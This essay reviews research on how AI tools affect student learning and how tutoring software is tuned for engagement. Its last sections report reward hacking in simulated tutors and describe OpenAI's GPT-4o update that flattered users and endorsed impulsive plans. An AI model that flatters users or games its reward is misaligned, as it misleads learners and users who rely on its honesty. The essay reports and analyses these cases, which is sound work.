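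The study compares two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into ChatGPT and copy the answer within seconds. A graph problem on ALEKS requires the student to read a plot and move points on the screen, so there is little to paste. A new curriculum or a weaker year group should affect both kinds of problem. But if students started using chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

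Among college students, time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 2.8% every three months, or 26.9% over the next eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in grade 5. Younger children have less freedom to use a chatbot unsupervised, so we would expect this pattern if AI was responsible. Before ChatGPT, college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the earlier trend can't explain the fall.

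Students may spend less time on a problem because they have found a more efficient way to learn. To check this, Rismanchian and colleagues examined a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it at a supervised test centre and others at home. After ChatGPT's release, response times for word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems on unsupervised tests but did not change on supervised ones. If students had become more efficient at word problems, they should have been faster in both places.

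ALEKS normally chooses each question according to how the student is doing, which makes results hard to compare. But it assigns one question in every 30 at random to check whether students remember earlier material, and these questions provide evidence about what students know. On them, the odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% when students were supervised and rose by 85% when they were unsupervised.

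Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Suppose students used to get 60% of word problems right, or odds of 1.5, and their results on graph problems stayed the same. A 25% fall takes the odds to 1.125, or about 53% right. An 85% rise takes them to 2.775, or about 74% right. A college would think its students had improved considerably if they took the test at home, but would see them getting worse if it supervised the same test.

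The supervised test therefore works like an audit test. Only its scores are protected from outside help, so the difference between the two trends indicates how much the unsupervised scores have become inflated. Unlike NAEP, it also gives students a good reason to try hard, because it determines which course they can take.

### How much the ALEKS study can prove

The fall in supervised scores is much less certain than the fall in study time. Rismanchian and colleagues had 3.2 million records of students learning, but only 6,698 supervised and 3,223 unsupervised answers to the randomly assigned questions. The margin of error on the 25% fall runs from 2% to 44%. If supervised performance had not really changed, a difference this large would still arise by chance about 4% of the time.

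The researchers also never observed anyone using AI. They argue that no other explanation they can identify predicts the whole pattern, including scores that fell under supervision and rose without it. But these two changes could have different causes. Students consulting a chatbot during tests at home would be enough to explain the rise. Supervised scores on word problems might have fallen because new college students were weaker readers, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. Teenagers' reading scores in the United States were already declining before ChatGPT, and many students who took the placement test in 2024 and 2025 had been in middle school or early high school during the pandemic. Supervised scores on word problems and graph problems had moved in parallel before ChatGPT's release, which counts against this explanation, but those records go back only to mid-2020.

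The study-time figures and the test results also come from different groups of students. Nobody has shown that the students who rushed through word problems were the ones who later got them wrong. There is strong evidence that students used AI to finish work faster, but only suggestive evidence that they learned less as a result.

Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. A company that sells practice software could benefit from evidence that outside chatbots undermine learning. But the paper also implies that the company's own unsupervised scores have become less trustworthy. ALEKS uses a student's answers to judge what the student has mastered, so a student who copies answers can get credit for skills they lack. A tutor that adapts to marks earned with a chatbot's help would overestimate students in the same way.

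The comparison will become harder to repeat because newer AI systems can read graphs and operate a web browser. Once students use them for graph problems too, the difference between the two kinds of problem will understate how much AI they use.

### Students who learned more with AI

Other experiments have found that students do better on unaided tests after using AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Half could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o ready on their computers. About two-thirds of them used it. The other half could use the web but no AI.

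All the students then took a short test without help. Those who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On a longer, unannounced test a week later, the difference was 3.9 points (0.21 SD). A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI had no effect.

Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, for instance by looking things up. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the immediate gain. When they left out everyone who admitted breaking the rules, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session a week later, so that result is the better measure of learning, though less precise.

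The students' essays show how misleading assisted work can be. A research assistant used the chat records to sort AI users by whether they had used ChatGPT to explain things, to do the work for them, or both. The table compares the first two groups with students who had no AI.

| How students used AI | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later, without AI | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| To explain things | +0.09 SD | +0.23 SD | +0.24 SD |
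| To do the work | +1.50 SD | −0.14 SD | −0.24 SD |

A lecturer who graded only the first essay would have given the highest marks to the students who apparently learned least. But only about six students, 9% of AI users, relied on it purely to do the work. Students also chose how to use AI, and the less diligent ones might have learned less without it too. Experiments that randomly assign students to different ways of using the same tool are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them, steering students towards using AI as a tutor raised later test scores. One of the four was the Turkish experiment, where the hint group did better in the exam than the group with plain GPT-4.

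The positive result from Middlebury is consistent with other experiments. Contractor and Reyes calculated an average gain of 0.19 SD (margin of error 0.08 to 0.29) across 14 others that gave students AI and then tested them without it. The loss in the Turkish group with plain GPT-4 is therefore an exception, though many of the 14 experiments tested specially designed tutors or compared AI with something other than ordinary study.

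The Middlebury experiment also left out the main effect that Rismanchian and colleagues detected. Students had nothing else to do during the 35 minutes, and both groups used nearly all of the time, whereas a student at home can stop after finishing early. Contractor and Reyes say that, for this reason, their findings do not imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning. They cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the loss from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other students scored the same.

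Time can't explain the Turkish result, because those sessions had a fixed length too. The task is a more likely reason. Students can copy the answer to a practice problem and move on, whereas the Middlebury students had to learn about a new subject, which ChatGPT was useful for explaining. The Middlebury students were also older, attended a selective college and had a better model. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

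### Extra English lessons in Nigeria

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, report a larger trial in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Students, typically 15 years old, signed up for twelve 90-minute after-school sessions held in June and July 2024, and a lottery decided which of them could attend. In the sessions, they worked in pairs on topics from their English course with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot then based on GPT-4. Teachers supplied an opening prompt that set the chatbot up as a tutor, then walked around the room keeping students on task.

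The students offered a place scored about 0.24 SD higher in English on a pencil-and-paper test at the end, and 0.21 SD higher on the school's regular English exam. The regular exam is better evidence because the school set it independently and it covered much more than the six weeks of sessions. Students could not have done well on it merely by learning to use Copilot.

The trial can't show how much of the gain came from AI, because it compared students who got 18 extra hours of supervised English with students who got no extra lessons. The same hours with a teacher or a good workbook might have worked as well, but no group in the trial tried either.

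Many students also missed the final test, including 36% of those offered a place and 50% of the others. If the absent students in the two groups differed, the estimate could be too high or too low. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the effect under pessimistic assumptions about who was missing and still found a gain. When they left out the largest school, the gain fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI.

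They also projected that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD. The measured effect is respectable, but the projection assumes that each extra session would help as much as the earlier ones, which a six-week trial can't establish. Gains of that size are also almost unheard of in education.

### Fifty-two papers

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026) found only 20 papers on AI in education that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. When Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the review for Stanford University's AI Hub for Education in November, they found 52, of which 42 examined tools for students. They conclude that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use improves learning consistently.

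Some of the studies suggest that a good tutor should sometimes give the answer. In one, American college students who immediately received the right answer with an explanation did better on a later test than students whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. Students can learn from an explained answer if they read it, and they may waste time working through a string of hints. Training penalised the ETH tutors for every dialogue that gave away the solution, so they could not have learned when giving it away helps.

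In another study, researchers added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform for American middle-school students. The tutor produced a clear gain on the practised material only when students had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. Students showed no significant overall improvement on a delayed test.

Walker and colleagues found a few studies in which gains lasted from three days to a week, but none that could show whether they last longer. Most of the new studies took place in colleges, and most papers in the collection they searched had not been peer-reviewed. The evidence is enough to show that AI help doesn't always harm learning and that students can get better marks with AI without learning more, but it can't yet show how a year of ordinary use affects schoolchildren.

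### Alpha School

Some companies already use test scores to sell AI-based schooling. Children at Alpha School, a group of private schools that began in Austin, Texas, spend about two hours a day on academic subjects, using software that chooses their next lesson. Adults called guides motivate them but do not teach in the usual way. The school advertises that its students learn at least twice as fast as others and that its classes score in the top 1 or 2% in the country.

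These figures come from MAP Growth, a computer-based test that many American schools use to track progress during the year. It is a better choice than a test the school wrote itself because the questions get harder or easier depending on a student's answers, so children see different ones and teachers can't easily drill them on a fixed list. But MAP Growth can't serve as an audit test here, because Alpha uses the results to attract parents and so has a strong interest in raising them.

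The high scores also depend on who enrols. The Austin campus has charged about $40,000 a year, and children from families who can pay that tend to score well anywhere. Measuring growth instead of the final score accounts for a child's starting point but not for help at home. Average growth can also rise if parents move children who are making slow progress to other schools.

"Twice as fast" is also hard to interpret without knowing the grade. Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 20 points, and a typical child gains 12 points a year in an early grade but only 5 in a later one. A child who learns twice as fast as is typical would gain an extra 12 points (0.6 SD) in the early grade, but only an extra 5 points (0.25 SD) in the later one.

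No independent study comparing Alpha's students with similar children elsewhere appears to exist, and Walker and colleagues discuss none. Pennsylvania's education department rejected a proposed online charter school based on the same model in early 2025, partly because it considered the model untested. Even a favourable comparison would be limited evidence about AI tutors, since much of the software sets adaptive exercises rather than talking with the child. If one of the schools was oversubscribed and admitted students by lottery, researchers could compare the winners with the losers, as they did with schools in Kenya and India.

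## AI tutors and learning apps that aim at engagement

Makers of AI tutors are tempted to aim for engagement, meaning how much people use a product, because students can't learn from a tutor they don't use. Susanna Loeb, who runs a Stanford University centre for research on tutoring, says in LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that the main thing researchers have found so far is that very few students use AI tutors. In one of the centre's studies, two school districts expected children to use an AI reading tutor for two half-hour sessions a week. According to LA School Report, the children averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. One of the researchers says in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that the children never came close to using the tutor enough for the researchers to find out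 whether it worked.

A student's total gain from an app is the hours of use multiplied by the gain per hour. Suppose a student practises for 10 hours a year and gains 0.008 SD an hour, or 0.08 SD in total. If reminders raise practice to 15 hours of the same quality, the total rises to 0.12 SD. But if the app gets those extra hours by replacing hard exercises with easy ones, and the gain per hour halves, the total falls to 0.06 SD. The company would see the same 50% rise in use in both cases.

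### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers online lessons and exercises, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, a lottery chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial sessions. In the other grades, students who were behind had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools included practice software without an AI tutor.

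Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions but did not give answers. The sessions were compulsory and an adult supervised them, so students had few of the usual reasons to avoid the software. They were scheduled for more than two hours of practice a week, but because of cancelled sessions, testing and absences they practised for about 30 minutes a week.

Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD a year more than the others, though the margin of error just includes zero. In the second year, when students practised more, the gain was 0.08 SD. Khan emphasises a higher figure, 0.14 SD, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. This is the second-year result scaled up to allow for students who had left the remedial programme, often because their scores had improved. The scaling assumes the programme did nothing more for them once they left, so 0.14 SD is too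 high if they kept benefiting.

The trial can't separate the effect of Khanmigo from that of Khan Academy's ordinary exercises, because students received both. An earlier study of the same exercises without Khanmigo found an average gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the time best. In Tennessee the gain was 0.0072 SD per hour, so practice alone could account for the whole gain.

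Khanmigo may have added so little because students seldom used it when they made mistakes. In second-year records for 563 students, 96% sent it at least one message, but the typical student did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The table shows what they sent.

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested request for help | 24.2% |
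| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The bare answers are hard to interpret because a student who types a number when asked for one may be thinking carefully or barely thinking.

In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open automatically. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo, although a count of open chat windows would have risen sharply. Khan Academy has since redesigned the product so that Khanmigo is more active during practice, but too late for the trial.

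The outcome test was MAP Growth, which Alpha School also uses in its advertising. Khan Academy used students' MAP scores to choose their exercises, so the practice may have matched this test unusually well. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's state test, which would be a better audit test because it has no link to the software.

### Goblins and the five-percent problem

A mathematics tutor called Goblins seems to have been better at getting students to use it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes its introduction to 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and students could type, draw on a virtual whiteboard or talk to a cartoon version of their teacher. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week. At the end of the year, those students scored 0.11 SD higher in mathematics than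 similar students who had used Goblins less or not at all.

The study was correlational, so it can't show that Goblins caused the difference. Students who kept solving problems may already have been keener on mathematics, and their scores might have risen anyway. Goblins, the company, still advertises the result as an effect of about 0.24 SD, comparable to the difference between a mediocre teacher and the best one in the district. A causal claim like this needs a randomised trial, which the organisation that commissioned the study hopes to fund.

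Education researchers speak of a "five-percent problem" because only about 5% of students use most learning software as much as its makers recommend. Makers can then report impressive results for this small and unusually diligent group. Whether Goblins avoided this problem depends on how much use counts as enough. Half the students did at least two problems a week, which takes about five minutes, but only 6% reached the more commonly recommended half hour a week. A company can choose its own definition of an engaged student, much as states chose their own cut scores under No Child Left Behind.

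### Lower grades at Maryland

The University of Maryland built a study assistant on GPT-4o that drew on each course's own materials, and tested it before offering it to the whole university. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports the results. In autumn 2025, the researchers randomly chose half of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, which had 2,379 students in all. The table compares sections of the same course with and without the assistant.

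| Outcome | Effect of access to the assistant |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD |
| Pages viewed on the course website | −0.37 SD |
| Days active on the course website | −0.51 SD |
| Participation in online course activities | −0.90 SD |

Engagement here means use of the course website, including quizzes, assignments and discussions, not use of the AI. Some of the fall in page views would be harmless if students were asking the assistant about deadlines instead of looking them up. A fall in participation is more worrying, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have displaced useful work. Across all the courses, including those without an exact match, the estimated loss in grades was 0.29 SD, just short of statistical significance.

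These effects are hard to reconcile with how little students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever tried it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole effect came from the students who used it, their grades must have fallen by 0.29/0.15, or about 1.9 SD, and their participation by roughly 6 SD, which is absurdly large.

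So either the assistant affected people who never opened it, or something else differed between the two groups of courses. Perhaps its arrival led instructors to run their courses differently, or encouraged students to use other chatbots. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few in one group who happened to set fewer online quizzes would also make a difference. These are guesses, but each is more plausible than a 6 SD effect on the users.

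The trial is also poor evidence about tutoring. At the end of the term, only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students towards an answer. The others left it set to answer directly. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the provost as saying that the university had no clear findings. The university has not yet offered the assistant more widely.

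Two smaller results are more believable evidence that students can use a tool more without learning more. Oreopoulos and Low report that in the Stanford reading study, assigning human tutors to encourage the children raised their use of the software but not their reading achievement. The children may still have used it too little to benefit. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found no significant benefit from an AI tutor in a university marketing course, and students who used it more often did no better than those who used it less.

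### Choosing a tutor's instructions

Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, tried to make a commercial AI tutor for Dutch high-school students more engaging. They trained a small program, called a router, to choose one of 20 sets of instructions for each conversation based on its subject and topic, and left the tutor's language model unchanged. One set told the tutor to have the student explain the topic as if teaching it. Another, called Coach, told it to begin every reply with a little praise or acknowledgement.

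The paper's title refers to better engagement, but the router's reward was a score for teaching quality, not a measure of use. A language model produced the score by checking each conversation for 14 features, such as whether the student showed understanding, and combining them. The researchers weighted the features by how well they matched people's judgements of what students had learned.

The researchers trained the router on simulated students, then tested it in 656 conversations with 359 real ones. Their main measure of engagement was whether a student went on to do formal exercises. With the company's fixed instructions, 19.6% of conversations led to exercises. The figure was 19.1% when the router used the instructions it rated highest, and 28.1% when it chose with some randomness. The increase to 28.1% looks promising but could be due to chance.

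The study could not properly measure learning because so few students did the exercises. Chang and colleagues found that students' accuracy was 76% after conversations with high teaching scores and 70% after those with low scores, a difference well within the range of chance. Even a larger difference would not have shown whether the router helped, because the comparison was between high- and low-scoring conversations, not between the router and the fixed instructions.

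In longer conversations, students with the router finished about three turns sooner. Chang and colleagues count this as greater efficiency, and they may be right, but a company that measured engagement by the number of messages would have counted it as a failure.

With simulated students, the router learned to favour asking students to do the explaining. It switched to Coach once it had feedback from real students, so the simulated ones were a poor guide to what would score well. Nobody knows whether the extra praise helped anyone learn.

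### Engagement with limits

A developer that trains software to maximise engagement could still restrict how the software does so. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) proposes a way to do this for software that chooses what a student practises next. In the paper's main simulations, the reward rises with activity and novelty, falls with difficulty, and does not include learning.

In the simplest example, one choice earns a reward of 1 and teaches nothing, while the other earns 0.6 and teaches a skill. Ordinary reinforcement learning picked the first 99.9% of the time.

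MC-CPO first removes some choices altogether. A concept becomes available only when the student's estimated mastery of everything it depends on passes a threshold, 70% in the larger simulations. A student who is weak at algebra therefore can't get calculus, however engaging the calculus exercises are. The method also sets budgets for three kinds of bad teaching: too little progress, too little mental effort, and engagement without any gain in mastery. Training then tries to maximise

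*J* − λ₁(*C*₁ − *d*₁) − λ₂(*C*₂ − *d*₂) − λ₃(*C*₃ − *d*₃)

*J* is total engagement, each *C* is the amount of one kind of bad teaching, each *d* is the limit on that amount, and each λ is a penalty weight. The ETH researchers had to choose their penalty weight by hand, but here the software raises a weight while the corresponding limit is exceeded and lowers it otherwise. In the two-choice example, MC-CPO picked the useless option only 0.04% of the time.

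Olukola and Rahimi then built simulations from the records of two learning platforms, Junyi Academy in Taiwan and a Chinese mathematics site (the XES3G5M dataset). MC-CPO raised simulated mastery gains by 18% on the Junyi data and 54% on the Chinese data, while engagement fell by 3% and 7%. No real student used the software. MC-CPO also often broke its budgets, even with a 10% allowance. None of the ten training runs met all three budgets on the Junyi data, and only two did on the Chinese data.

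In the Chinese results, the scores without MC-CPO were 34.64 for engagement and 69.92 for the severity of reward hacking. An earlier simulation produced exactly the same two figures, although it had a different number of concepts and used no student records. The student records may therefore have had little influence on the Chinese results.

Olukola and Rahimi conclude that ordinary penalties are not enough to prevent reward hacking, because the ones they tried made no difference. But in the ETH experiment, a penalty cut the rate of handing over answers from 90% to 5%, so Olukola and Rahimi's conclusion may hold only for simulations like theirs.

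### Does a quarter of practice show reward hacking?

They also report that 26.5% of the 340,988 Junyi Academy interactions they analysed show the pattern behind reward hacking, which they counted when a student answered correctly and the platform did not immediately raise its rating of the student's mastery. Those interactions are about 2% of the 16.2 million recorded on the platform.

Much ordinary practice counts as "engagement without learning" under this definition. If a platform raises a student's rating after three correct answers in a row, a student who learns a skill and gets three questions right will produce two such events before the upgrade. A student who revises a skill already at the top rating can't earn an upgrade, so every correct answer counts as an event, even if the revision prevents forgetting.

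The count shows that correct answers and upgrades are different things, so a company that counts only correct answers could overestimate progress. That alone is not reward hacking, which also requires a system that optimises for a reward. The count does not show that Junyi's software was trained to maximise correct answers, or that it chose easy questions to get them. To tell whether the 26.5% was wasted effort, we would need to know whether students with many such answers did worse on a later unaided test.

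The corresponding figure for the Chinese site is 3.1%, but the two rates don't measure the same thing. The Chinese dataset has no platform upgrades, so Olukola and Rahimi estimated mastery from students' correct answers. Because that estimate rises when students answer correctly, it will seldom conflict with their answers.

### Duolingo's reminders

Duolingo, a language-learning app, has published unusually detailed research on how it gets people to return. Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles explained how the app chooses the wording of its daily reminders in a 2020 paper, *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*. The algorithm favours messages that have led more people to complete a lesson within two hours, but gives a message lower priority if the person has seen it recently, because its novelty wears off. It raised daily users by 0.5% and the retention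 of new users by 2% compared with an already strong system.

Completing a lesson is closer to learning than opening the app is, and an extra lesson probably does most people some good. However, the experiment measured only whether people came back, so it doesn't show whether their Spanish improved.

Settles and Brendan Meeder had earlier tried to raise engagement through the teaching itself. Their 2016 paper, *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, estimates how quickly each learner forgets each word. The chance of remembering a word is

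*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *t* is the number of days since the learner last practised it and *h* is its half-life in that learner's memory. With a half-life of four days, the chance is 50% after four days and 25% after eight. The app can use this to bring back words that the learner is about to forget. In a live experiment, a version of the model raised daily engagement by 12%. Well-timed revision ought to help memory too, so here the two goals plausibly agree, though the live experiment tested only engagement.

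Duolingo's researchers have also tested what some users know. In 2021 Xiangying Jiang and colleagues reported that people who had finished the beginners' material in Spanish or French read and listened about as well as university students after four semesters. This is good evidence that persistent users can reach a useful level. But the study leaves out everyone who gave up, and it can't show how much people learn from doing one more lesson because of a reminder.

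### Training on users' approval

Approval ratings are another measure of engagement, and OpenAI has described what can happen when a company trains a chatbot on them. On 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

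In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the company believed the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

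OpenAI had made several changes at once and thought the combination might have caused the problem, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed on their own. It also involved a general chatbot, and nobody measured its effect on learning. The closest evidence from teaching comes from the medical tutor ClinTutor-R1, which became too agreeable when an early reward favoured friendliness.

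One can reasonably infer that a tutor trained on students' ratings would drift the same way. A student who thinks that ½ + ⅓ = ⅖ may well be happier if the tutor praises the attempt and moves on than if it asks for another try. The student may press thumbs-down because the tutor explained the mistake badly, or simply because it pointed the mistake out.
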